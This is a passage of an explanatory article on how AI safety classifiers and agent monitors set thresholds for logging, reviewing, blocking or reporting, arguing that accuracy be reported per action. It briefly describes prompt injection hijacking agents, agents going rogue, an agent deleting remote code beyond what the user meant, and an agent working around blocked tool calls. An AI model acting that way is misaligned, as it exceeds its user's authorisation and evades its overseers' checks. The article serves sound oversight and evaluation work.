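# Reporting the accuracy of AI safety classifiers separately for each action an alert can trigger

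## Safety classifiers, thresholds and the actions an alert can trigger

A safety classifier is a program, usually a machine-learning model, that examines what people send to an AI system, what the system answers or what it does, and estimates how likely each item is to be harmful. Companies use classifiers to catch requests for help with weapons or malware, and to stop AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by running commands and calling other software) from deleting or leaking things they should not. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the classifier raises an alert. The system may then add a line to a log that nobody reads, pass the item to a human reviewer, refuse to answer or close the user's account. In a few cases, the company tells the police.

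Developers often sum up a classifier's accuracy in one or two numbers. Companies use these numbers to help decide whether to switch the classifier on, how strict to make it and how many reviewers to hire, so it matters which alerts the numbers are based on.

### From text to a score

One of the simplest designs is the linear probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained one at Anthropic to catch requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As a language model writes its answer, it produces a long list of internal numbers, called activations, at every token (a word or piece of a word). The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

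$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\psi_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, $W$ for the weights and $b$ for the constant. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of 3 gives about 0.95. The researchers set $W$ and $b$ by training on exchanges labelled harmful or harmless. During training they also averaged the sum over a window of neighbouring tokens, because otherwise a single token with an extremely high value could flag a whole answer.

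Other classifiers are themselves language models. OpenAI's moderation model for developers returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment or self-harm, along with an overall yes-or-no flag. An agent's tool call is also text, a command with its arguments, so a classifier can score it in the same way. OpenAI's model covers the arguments and outputs of tool calls but not the names and descriptions of the tools. The scores can change as OpenAI upgrades the model, and the company warns that policies based on them may need recalibration.

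### From a score to an action

A score has no effect until someone attaches a threshold to it, and one score can have several. CASCADE is a defence against prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in a file, web page or tool description to hijack an agent. According to its description, CASCADE allows text that scores below 0.36, refers text that scores between 0.36 and 0.49 to a person, and denies anything higher. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), who built CASCADE, audited it in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* and found that it did not always behave as described.

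Operators often choose a threshold by first deciding what alert rate they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of one classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. For a later version with two classifiers in a row, they instead set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks from internal testing. About 10% of traffic then went on to the second classifier, which uses more compute. A 10% refusal rate would have made the product unusable, but an alert at the first stage leads only to a second check.

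The action seldom depends on the score alone. *HaloGuard 1.0*, a 2026 paper on an openly available classifier, gives the example of automatically blocking a high-confidence cyber-abuse prompt but sending a lower-confidence request for regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human queue. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that the group determines whether Anthropic allows, monitors or blocks the request. The action can also depend on repetition. When an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email, and it cuts off access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days.

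Sometimes the customer picks the action. Microsoft lets customers set some of its filters either to only annotate flagged content or to remove it as well. The same score from the same model can therefore stop a response in one product and have no visible effect in another.

### Refusal classifiers and monitors

The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built is part of a refusal classifier, which screens a model's answers. It checks whether the content of an exchange would help somebody make a weapon. The adversary is the user, who may disguise the request.

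Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that watches what the company's coding agent does. Before the agent runs a shell command, fetches a web page or changes files outside its project, a classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, which might sway the result. The classifier first returns a yes or no, and only a yes leads to a second pass with written reasoning. The first pass uses an instruction to err on the side of blocking instead of a numerical threshold. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have run in this mode by default since August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

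Whether a monitor should treat an agent's action as harmful depends largely on whether the user authorised it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent started deleting copies of the code on a remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. The same command would have been harmless if the user had asked for it. People who label test cases for a monitor therefore need to see the conversation as well as the command. Below, "harmful" means whatever a given classifier is meant to catch, such as a dangerous answer or an unauthorised deletion.

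### The error rates

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 messages, of which 20 are harmful, at one fixed threshold.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Five figures follow from these invented counts:

- The detection rate, also called recall or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 16 of 20, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%.
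- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 16 of 65, or about 25%.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it flags, rightly or wrongly: 65 of 1,000, or 6.5%.
- The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. The 49 mistakes here are 5% of the harmless messages, which is the false-positive rate, but they are also 75% of the alerts, which makes precision 25%. The false-positive rate matters to users who send harmless messages, while precision matters to the reviewers who work through the alerts. Precision also falls as harm becomes rarer, even if the classifier doesn't change. The flag rate is the only performance figure here that an operator can measure on live traffic without knowing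 which messages were harmful. Where harm is very rare, it nearly equals the false-positive rate.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) writes it as a count over pairs:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|} \sum_{i \in P} \sum_{j \in N} \mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j]$$

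$P$ is the set of harmful items, $N$ is the set of harmless ones, and $s$ is the score. The bracketed term equals 1 when the harmful item scores higher and 0 otherwise. The example has 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one harmful and one harmless item. An AUROC of 0.95 would mean the classifier put 18,620 of them in the right order, while random scores would give 0.5. The table isn't enough to calculate the AUROC, which depends on all 1,000 scores, because it records only which side of one threshold each score fell on.

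### What an alert can set off

The actions below run roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

| Action | Who bears the cost of a false alert | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The operator, who stores the record, and slightly the user, whose text it contains | Yes, by deleting the record |
| Warn | Whoever reads a needless warning | Mostly; the reader can disregard it |
| Escalate to a second classifier | The operator, in computing cost, and the user, in delay | Yes, if the second classifier clears the item |
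| Escalate to a person | The reviewer, in time, and the user, in privacy | The decision can; the reading cannot |
| Fall back to a weaker model | The user, who gets a less capable answer | Usually, by rewording or switching back |
| Block | The user or agent that loses the response or tool call | Usually, by rewording or retrying |
| Suspend an account | The account holder, who loses all access | Only if the operator allows an appeal, and the lost time is gone |
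| Refer to the police | The person whom the company names | No |

The order is a rule of thumb, since the harm a mistaken action does depends on the system around it. When Anthropic's monitor wrongly blocks a tool call, the coding agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so the mistake leads to a single retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent stops and asks a person. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the process instead, which could lose hours of work.

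Falling back to another model is less disruptive than a block because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that a flagged biology or cybersecurity request may go to one of the company's less capable Opus models. The user sees a notice and can switch back. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning are blocked without a fallback.

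Only some suspensions can currently be reversed. Users can appeal a ban from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), and the company promises in *Transparency & content moderation* to reverse the action if the appeal succeeds. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can give each of their own users an identifier, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole business. OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that it cannot currently unblock such an identifier. A false-positive rate that is acceptable for ChatGPT bans might therefore be far too high for identifier blocks.

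Reviewers may also have to consider a single alert for several of the actions in the table. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that human reviewers banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a police referral then required. She wrote that OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and would now refer the account. The alert was therefore correct as grounds for a ban, but whether it was correct as grounds for a referral depended on which criteria applied. This makes it hard to mark each alert simply as right or wrong, because the mark can change with the action.

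### Three kinds of blended figure

A blended figure is a single accuracy number computed over alerts that trigger different actions, or over thresholds that no action uses. It arises in three ways.

A developer can pool alerts that trigger different actions when calculating accuracy. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran CASCADE on 5,000 texts, 3,479 of them malicious and 1,521 benign. In one set-up, it denied 51 texts and referred 3,424, or 68.5% of the total, to a person. If referrals and denials both count as flags, the detection rate is 94.77% and the false-positive rate is 11.70%. If only denials count, the rates are 0.80% and 1.51%. A reader who saw only the first pair of rates would think CASCADE was a strong detector, without knowing that it sent most texts to human review and blocked very few.

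The denial figures are a poor guide to CASCADE itself because a fault distorted them. All 23 wrongful denials came from a component meant for checking outputs, which the software had run on a copy of the input. A second, cleaner comparison in the same audit added a local language model that turned 1,492 referrals into denials, 49 of them of benign texts. Denials rose from 51 to 1,543, but the pooled detection and false-positive rates did not change.

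Threshold-free scores such as AUROC average over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives only a similar score, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all detection rates. The values run from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. A developer who wants to block messages scoring above 0.8 for "illicit" content has to measure how many harmless messages this would stop, because that number can't be worked out from the category's area of 0.747. A good overall ranking also doesn't guarantee good detection at a particular threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found detectors that ranked a family of attacks well but caught few of them at the strict threshold meant for deployment.

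The remaining kind is a score at one threshold that no action uses. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) picks its thresholds to maximise macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, and macro-F1 averages it over the harmful and harmless classes. This is a fair way to compare models, but an operator would block at the resulting threshold only by coincidence. The paper also reports detection rates at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. These are closer to practice, but even the 1% rate is about ten times the 0.1% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues aimed for.

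### The question

People deciding whether to deploy a safety classifier may need to know its accuracy for each action an alert can trigger, which a single figure doesn't show. A single figure does let researchers compare classifiers, and it may be the best a supplier can offer. OpenAI, for example, does not know what each developer will do with its moderation scores, and it advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

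The company that chooses the action knows, or can find out, which alerts blocked an answer and which only reached a log. Some decisions already rest on more detailed figures than a single total. Anthropic charges for certain requests that its Fable classifiers stop before any output appears, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but only in the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest. Those rates are split by subject rather than by action, but the company could not have used a single rate for all categories to find where a wrongful charge was least likely. Raw counts for one action are not enough either. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for that number. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell whether 200 referrals is many or few, let alone how many were mistakes.

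## How a blended figure misleads, and how costs set a threshold for each action

In this invented example, a company runs a classifier, A, over 1,000,000 exchanges between users and a chatbot, of which 1,000 are harmful. The system blocks the exchanges with the highest scores, sends the next band to a human reviewer and only logs the band below that.

| What the system does | Harmful | Harmless | Share of the group that is harmful |
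|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| Escalates to a reviewer | 300 | 9,700 | 3% |
| Logs only | 100 | 49,900 | 0.2% |
| Nothing (no alert) | 100 | 939,300 | 0.01% |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |

If the company pools all 60,600 alerts, A has a detection rate of 90%, a false-positive rate of 6% and a precision of 1.5%. For blocks alone, the detection rate is 50%, the false-positive rate is 0.01% and precision is 83%.

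The pooled figures make A look both more disruptive and more protective than it is. A manager worried about annoying customers would take the 6% to mean that A blocks one harmless request in 17, and might reject it, but A blocks only about one in 10,000. The 90% would lead a manager worried about weapons to think that A stops nine harmful exchanges in ten, when it blocks five and leaves three to a reviewer, who may miss them.

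Log-only alerts make up 50,000 of the 60,600 alerts in the pool. If the engineers lower the logging threshold and record another 50,000 exchanges, 20 of them harmful, the pooled false-positive rate rises from 6% to 11% and precision falls from 1.5% to 0.8%, even though no additional users lose an answer and no reviewer has extra work.

Plain accuracy, the share of all exchanges that a classifier sorts correctly, is even less useful. Classifier A scores 94%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the same complaint about medical models in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. The rarer the disease, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy by declaring everybody healthy. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*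 that accuracy treats a false positive and a miss as equally bad. For classifier A, that would make an unnecessary log entry as bad as a missed request for a nerve agent. Flores and colleagues also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024, and found that accuracy was still the most common measure at two of them.

### Choosing the wrong classifier

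Suppose a supplier offers the company a second classifier, B, which flags 920 harmful exchanges where A flags 900. For simplicity, assume that B produces the same number of false positives as A and splits them between the three actions in the same way.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled detection rate | 90% | 92% |
| Pooled false-positive rate | 6% | 6% |
| Harmful exchanges blocked | 500 | 300 |
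| Harmful exchanges escalated | 300 | 300 |
| Harmful exchanges only logged | 100 | 320 |
| Harm stopped, if reviewers stop 80% of what they see | 740 | 540 |

B is slightly better on the pooled figures. But it gives many harmful exchanges middling scores, so they are logged but not stopped. With B, 460 harmful exchanges get through instead of 260.

AUROC is also misleading here. The table gives three points on each classifier's curve of detection rate against false-positive rate, and joining them with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.942 for A and 0.945 for B. B's advantage comes from low-scoring traffic, on which the company takes no action. A does better at false-positive rates below 1%, a range that makes up a tiny part of the area under the curve but determines what the system blocks or escalates.

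A pooled detection rate is a good measure when every alert leads to the same action. If the company sent every alert to a reviewer and blocked nothing automatically, B would stop 736 harmful exchanges and A would stop 720, so the pooled figures would give the right answer.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, found a similar reversal in real data, though in a field far from AI safety. Their classifier predicts from weather and river flow whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon, and each day the system either accepts the prediction or refers it to an expert. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. A model built to predict the classifier's mistakes ranked them better than the classifier's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But using it raised the cost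 per day from 0.416 to 0.567, mostly because it sent 44% of days to the expert instead of 31%. The result comes from one river and an illustrative set of costs, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

### Why rare harm needs such a low false-positive rate

Bayes' rule shows how quickly precision falls as harm becomes rarer. With a base rate $b$, a detection rate $d$ and a false-positive rate $f$:

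$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

People tend to ignore $b$ when they judge an alarm, which is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) begins with a medical example. A test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the 99% of sick people who do.

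Axelsson then imagined a small computer network with a couple of dozen users. It produces about a million log records a day, and an average intrusion leaves traces in ten of them, so Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events. Two of these events are intrusions. Suppose a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one harmless event in 100,000:

$$\frac{0.00002 \times 1}{0.00002 \times 1 + 0.99998 \times 0.00001} \approx 0.67$$

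A third of the detector's alarms are still false. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls only slightly, to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, the detector raises about 100 false alarms a day for at most two real ones, and precision drops to 2%. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness is limited mainly by how well it avoids false alarms.

The argument also depends on how people react to false alarms. Axelsson believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore a detector that was usually wrong, but his evidence came from power stations, paper mills and ships. Nobody had tested the claim in intrusion detection, which *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) later aimed to do.

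The same arithmetic applies to AI monitors. One monitor in *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that go rogue, has a detection rate of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. Its precision is about 60%, because 8.1% of the test cases are rogue. The paper treats 8.1% as a realistic base rate, but a company whose agents misbehave in one session out of 1,000 would get a precision of about 1.7% from the same two rates. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors, puts a stated deployment base rate into the precision formula instead of relying on the mix of cases in its test set.

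Axelsson assumed that every alarm reaches a person. When there are several actions, the formula gives a different requirement for each. At the example's base rate of 0.1%, an action that catches half of all harm has a precision of 83% if its false-positive rate is 0.01%, 33% if the rate is 0.1%, and 5% if it is 1%. A precision of 5% might be fine for a reviewer's queue but would be awful for blocks. For a log, even a 6% false-positive rate may not matter much. How precise each action needs to be depends on costs.

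### Deriving the thresholds

Suppose stopping a harmful exchange is worth 1,000, in dollars or any other unit. A wrong block costs 500, a review costs 10, and reviewers stop 80% of the harm they see. A log-only alert has no immediate effect, so for now it counts as doing nothing.

"Worth" here means the difference between two outcomes. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example in which an undetected disease costs 95 and a detected, treated one costs 15, so detection is worth 80. Similarly, if a blocked user finds half of the information elsewhere, the company shouldn't credit the block with preventing the whole harm.

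Let $p$ be the probability that an exchange is harmful, $V$ the value of stopping harm, $F$ the cost of a wrong block, $R$ the cost of a review, and $s$ the share of harm that reviewers stop. On average, blocking is worth $Vp - F(1-p)$, reviewing is worth $sVp - R$, and doing nothing is worth zero. Comparing these options in pairs gives three thresholds for $p$.

| Comparison | The first option is better when | In the example |
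|---|---|---|
| Block or do nothing | $p > \dfrac{F}{V+F}$ | $p > 33\%$ |
| Review or do nothing | $p > \dfrac{R}{sV}$ | $p > 1.25\%$ |
| Block or review | $p > \dfrac{F-R}{(1-s)V+F}$ | $p > 70\%$ |

The company should therefore log or ignore anything below 1.25%, review anything between 1.25% and 70%, and block anything above 70%.

The blocking threshold more than doubles once review is available, because review is the better choice for some exchanges that would otherwise be worth blocking. For example, blocking an exchange with a 50% chance of being harmful gains 500 on average from the harm stopped and loses 250 from the risk of a mistake, for a net gain of 250. Reviewing it gains 400 and costs 10, for a net gain of 390. The right threshold for a block therefore depends on what else the company could do with the exchange, and a company that no longer has reviewers should lower its blocking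 threshold to 33%.

The formula for choosing between blocking and doing nothing is standard. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses it to decide which alerts a security team should look at. The version with three options goes back at least to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derives two thresholds for a doctor. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat straight away above the upper one, and order a test first in between.

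With these costs, classifier A's blocks gain 500,000 from harm stopped and lose 50,000 from mistakes. Its escalations gain 240,000 and cost 100,000 in reviews. A's total net gain is 590,000, compared with 390,000 for B. Logging is the right choice for A's lowest band because reviewing those 50,000 alerts would cost 500,000 and stop harm worth 80,000.

The pooled precision of 1.5% would have misled the company. Because it is just above the 1.25% at which review breaks even, sending every alert to a reviewer would have seemed worthwhile. That would yield 114,000, less than a fifth of what the three actions yield together. Blocking every alert would lose nearly 29 million.

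Precision for each action is much better than a pooled figure, but it is still an average over a group, and the right place for a threshold depends on the exchanges close to it. A's blocks are 83% harmful, which is above 70%. But suppose that of the 600 blocked exchanges, 500 are 90% harmful and 100 are 50% harmful. The company would do better to send those 100 to a reviewer, and it can find this out only by checking a sample from just above the blocking threshold.

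### What the derivation assumes

The thresholds are probabilities, but a classifier's scores may not be. Scores are calibrated if, for instance, 70% of the exchanges that score 0.7 are harmful. A classifier can rank exchanges well without being calibrated. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine dividing every prediction of a cancer model by ten. Its AUROC stays the same because the order of the patients hasn't changed, but a man with a 40% risk is told that his risk is 4% and skips a biopsy he needs.

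Test data can cause an even larger error. Suppose a developer calibrates a classifier on data in which half of the exchanges are harmful. A score of 0.7 then corresponds to odds of harm of 7 to 3. In live traffic, the odds of harm start at 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same exchange has only about a 0.2% chance of being harmful, assuming that harmful and harmless exchanges otherwise look as they did in the test. A company that blocked everything scoring above 0.7 would think it was following the rule, but near that threshold it would block more than 400 harmless exchanges for every harmful one.

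Low thresholds are especially hard to calibrate because a developer needs a lot of data to tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk. Yu and colleagues faced this problem with 1,195 days of data. At their costs, a prediction that the river was safe needed a review if it had more than a 1% chance of being wrong.

The calculation also assumes that review happens in time. If the reviewer reads the exchange an hour after the user received a weapon recipe, the share of harm prevented, $s$, may be close to zero, and the escalation adds cost but does little more than record the exchange. If a partial delay means reviewers stop only 50% of the harm instead of 80%, the threshold for review is 2% and the threshold for blocking is 49%.

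The derivation also assumes that reviewers never stop a harmless exchange by mistake. If they wrongly stop 1% of the harmless exchanges they see, at the usual cost of 500, the review threshold rises from 1.25% to about 1.9%, because nearly everything in that part of the queue is harmless. The blocking threshold hardly changes. Yu and colleagues allow for both kinds of mistake in their rule. They also note that referring cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier on those particular cases. In their data, that required a reviewer who was about 93% accurate.

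The assumption that $s$ is fixed is also doubtful if the company sends reviewers too many cases. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a person who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions. This reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a floor of 20%. Turan assumed the shape of this decline rather than measuring it in people. But if real reviewers decline in a similar way, lowering the escalation threshold changes $s$, so the company has to choose the threshold and the workload together.

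Limited review capacity changes the thresholds even when reviewers never tire. Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions that a company can make one at a time from those that share a fixed quota. Reviews usually share a quota. Yu and colleagues show that a limited number of reviews should go to the cases where review saves the most compared with the alternative. In the example, these are the exchanges with about a 33% chance of harm, where blocking and doing nothing are equally good and the company has the most to learn from a review. At 69%, blocking is almost as good as a review. If reviewers are so busy that each extra review displaces another worth 100, a review effectively costs 110, and the range in which review is the best choice shrinks from 1.25–70% to about 14–56%.

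Finally, the company has to be able to put all of these costs on one scale. This is the hardest assumption to satisfy.

### Cost-based intrusion response

Computer security researchers were comparing the costs of different responses more than twenty years ago. In 2002, Lee, Fan and colleagues, in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, proposed that a detection system should respond to an attack only if the damage would cost at least as much as the response. Otherwise it should just log the attack. They assigned relative costs to the attacks in a public data set, including these:

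| Attack | Damage | Response | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a machine remotely | 100 | 60 | Respond |
| Guessing a password to get user access | 50 | 20 | Respond |
| Crashing a system with a malformed message | 30 | 10 | Respond |
| Scanning for weak points | 2 | 5 | Log |

Their treatment of false alarms closely resembles reporting by action. If the system mistakes harmless traffic for an attack it would respond to, the cost is that of the response plus a penalty for disrupting a legitimate user. If it mistakes the traffic for a scan, which it would only log, there is no cost beyond computing, which they counted separately. Two detectors with the same number of false alarms can therefore have very different costs.

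In a test by Lee and colleagues, the choice of action mattered more than the choice of model. They ran six detection models on simulated traffic from a military network. Responding to every detected attack cost about 10% more in total than responding only to the attacks that were worth it and logging the rest. That comparison assumes a correct response prevents all the damage. Across the six models, the correlation between error rate and cost was about 0.9, although the researchers reported no strong link between the two. The model with the lowest cost wasn't the most accurate one, but the difference between those two was under half a percent.

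Their rule leaves out the detector's confidence. Adding a probability turns the rule into a threshold like the ones above. If a false alarm costs only the response, responding to a remote takeover is worthwhile when its probability is above 60% (60/100), and responding to a crash attack is worthwhile above 33% (10/30). No probability is high enough to justify responding to a scan. A comparable table for AI classifiers would have a row for each kind of misuse, such as cyber-abuse or self-harm, each with its own threshold.

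In credit-card fraud the costs are easier to compare, because both are in dollars. Lee and colleagues describe issuers that let a suspicious payment through when the amount is smaller than the cost of investigating it. In *Cost-based Modeling for Fraud and Intrusion Detection*, Stolfo, Fan and colleagues call accuracy and ROC analysis, which AUROC comes from, misleading for this kind of work.

An operator can also wait for more evidence before acting. Acting on every alert is expensive when most are false, but ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from this dilemma, which Axelsson described, and works out how long to wait after an alert before acting on it. In its simulations, a simplified waiting rule did better than acting after a fixed number of alerts, as many "three strikes" policies do. The thresholds derived above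 treat each exchange separately, so they suit blocks better than account suspensions, where a company can look at weeks of behaviour before deciding.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers have a standard way to report accuracy at a threshold that reflects costs. It is called net benefit, and it belongs to a method named decision curve analysis, introduced in 2006. For $n$ patients and a threshold $t$:

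$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The last term is an exchange rate. As Vickers and colleagues explain, a doctor who orders a biopsy only when the risk of aggressive prostate cancer is at least 10% accepts up to nine needless biopsies for each cancer found. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so each needless biopsy subtracts a ninth of the benefit of finding one cancer. Researchers then compare the model's net benefit with that of two policies that need no model, treating everybody and treating nobody.

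In the earlier example, the threshold for blocking rather than doing nothing is 33%, and the exchange rate is one half. A's blocks have a net benefit of 500 − 100/2 = 450 per million exchanges, which is equivalent to stopping 450 harmful exchanges without blocking any harmless ones. B's blocks score 250, and blocking nothing scores zero. If someone applied the formula to the pooled alerts, A would score −28,950 and B −28,930. Both would appear far worse than blocking nothing, and B would again rank above A. The formula is sound, but pooling the alerts makes it count 59,600 harmless exchanges as blocked when they were not.

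Doctors disagree about how to weigh a missed cancer against needless surgery, so researchers calculate net benefit over a range of thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues do this for ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for advanced surgery between 5% and 40%. The researchers tested the model on 894 women, and its net benefit was higher than that of both default policies throughout that range. A hospital therefore didn't have to agree on a single threshold before using it.

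Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures. They advise against F1, which neither rewards correct probabilities nor properly accounts for costs. They recommend AUROC, but alongside a calibration plot, net benefit and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each group of patients. AUROC measures only how well a model separates the sick from the healthy, and no value of it is high enough to show that a model is useful.

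### Harm that nobody can price

One objection to setting thresholds from costs is that it requires putting a price on harm, and nobody knows the price of helping someone make a biological weapon. Lee and colleagues, writing about far smaller harms, warned that attempts to quantify every cost usually produce misleading results because some costs can't be converted into dollars. They recommended relative scales instead.

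The choice of costs can also determine which policy comes out best. In Turan's cost table for coding agents, letting through an action that should have been blocked costs 50, and escalating a safe one to a person costs 1. Escalating then has the lower expected cost whenever an action has more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. On Turan's 125 deliberately difficult actions, the lowest-cost policy was to escalate almost everything. Turan notes that the 50 is a chosen value and that a less extreme ratio would have given a different answer.

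One response is to try a range of values and see which decisions change. The table below raises the value of stopping harm and keeps the other costs from the example.

| Value of stopping one harmful exchange | Review pays above | Block instead of reviewing above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.25% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 0.125% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 0.0125% | 2.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00125% | 0.24% |

A's escalated exchanges are 3% harmful on average, so the company should review them at a value of 1,000 or 10,000 and block them at 100,000. The logged exchanges are 0.2% harmful, so they are worth reviewing at 10,000 and above. At 1,000,000, even the exchanges with no alert are worth reviewing, which means reading everything. The company probably can't do that, but the result shows that its classifier is too weak for harm of that size.

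Some decisions stay the same across most of the range. At the first three values in the table, A stops more harm than B even if the company adjusts its actions to suit each value, and both block the same number of harmless exchanges. At 1,000,000, the company would also block the exchanges that B only logged, since 0.6% of them are harmful. B would then stop 984 harmful exchanges against A's 960 but block 49,900 more harmless ones, making the two almost equal overall. A company that puts the value well below a million can therefore choose A without knowing the exact value. For cases where the answer does vary, Flores and colleagues propose a more formal version, in which researchers average a classifier's losses over only the plausible range of costs.

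*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) takes a similar view of catastrophic risk. It estimates the expected harm from releasing advanced models with hacking skills under different safeguards, and describes the structure of the calculation as more important than the dollar figure. The calculation separates the harm that would happen anyway from the harm that AI adds, then estimates how much of the added harm each safeguard removes. On the paper's June 2026 estimates, keeping the most advanced models internal was the only option clearly within its acceptable range. The paper says its inputs are scenario assumptions that still need to be replaced with measured data, so the ranking of the options deserves more trust than the totals.

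A company can also avoid naming a price by limiting false positives. It might block at most 100 harmless exchanges per million and send reviewers at most 10,000 cases, then pick the classifier that catches the most harm within those limits. A catches 50% of the harm within the blocking limit, and B catches 30%. Cunningham and colleagues did something like this when they set a threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. This is practical because a company usually knows better how many complaints and reviews it can handle than what a catastrophe would cost.

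Setting a target miss rate instead can cause too many false alarms. On Turan's difficult cases, letting no dangerous action through meant escalating nearly every safe one too. Van Calster and colleagues object to such targets in general because they are set without weighing the costs. They write that requiring a model to find at least 90% of cancers can imply very different thresholds, depending on how common the disease is and how good the model is, even though the requirement sounds reasonable.

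The objection also applies to false-positive budgets, because any budget implies a value for stopping a harmful exchange. A company can work out that value from the least suspicious exchanges that fit within the budget. If 50% of those are harmful and the company sends anything less suspicious to a reviewer, then with the example's other costs it is acting as though stopping a harmful exchange were worth 2,400. If 10% are harmful, the implied value is 22,000. Both figures are far too high for a rude message but far too low for a working nerve agent recipe, for which the company should either block more or find a better classifier.

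## Testing a threshold: the unit counted, the traffic and the sample

Because a classifier's scores are often poorly calibrated, many developers set an action's threshold by limiting its false-positive rate instead of weighing the harm from each kind of error. A company might set the limit at 0.1% for blocks and 5% for escalations. A threshold that stays within its limit on test data can still produce a false-positive rate several times that limit in use.

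### From a budget to a score

The developer collects harmless items that the classifier did not see in training, scores them, and puts the threshold where only the budgeted share scores higher. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a 5% budget, the threshold is the 950th score from the bottom, and 50 prompts lie above it. In the notation of *Beyond AUROC*:

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

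Here $C$ is the set of harmless items, $s(x)$ is the score of item $x$, $\alpha$ is the budget, and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile, the value that a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the scores are at or below.

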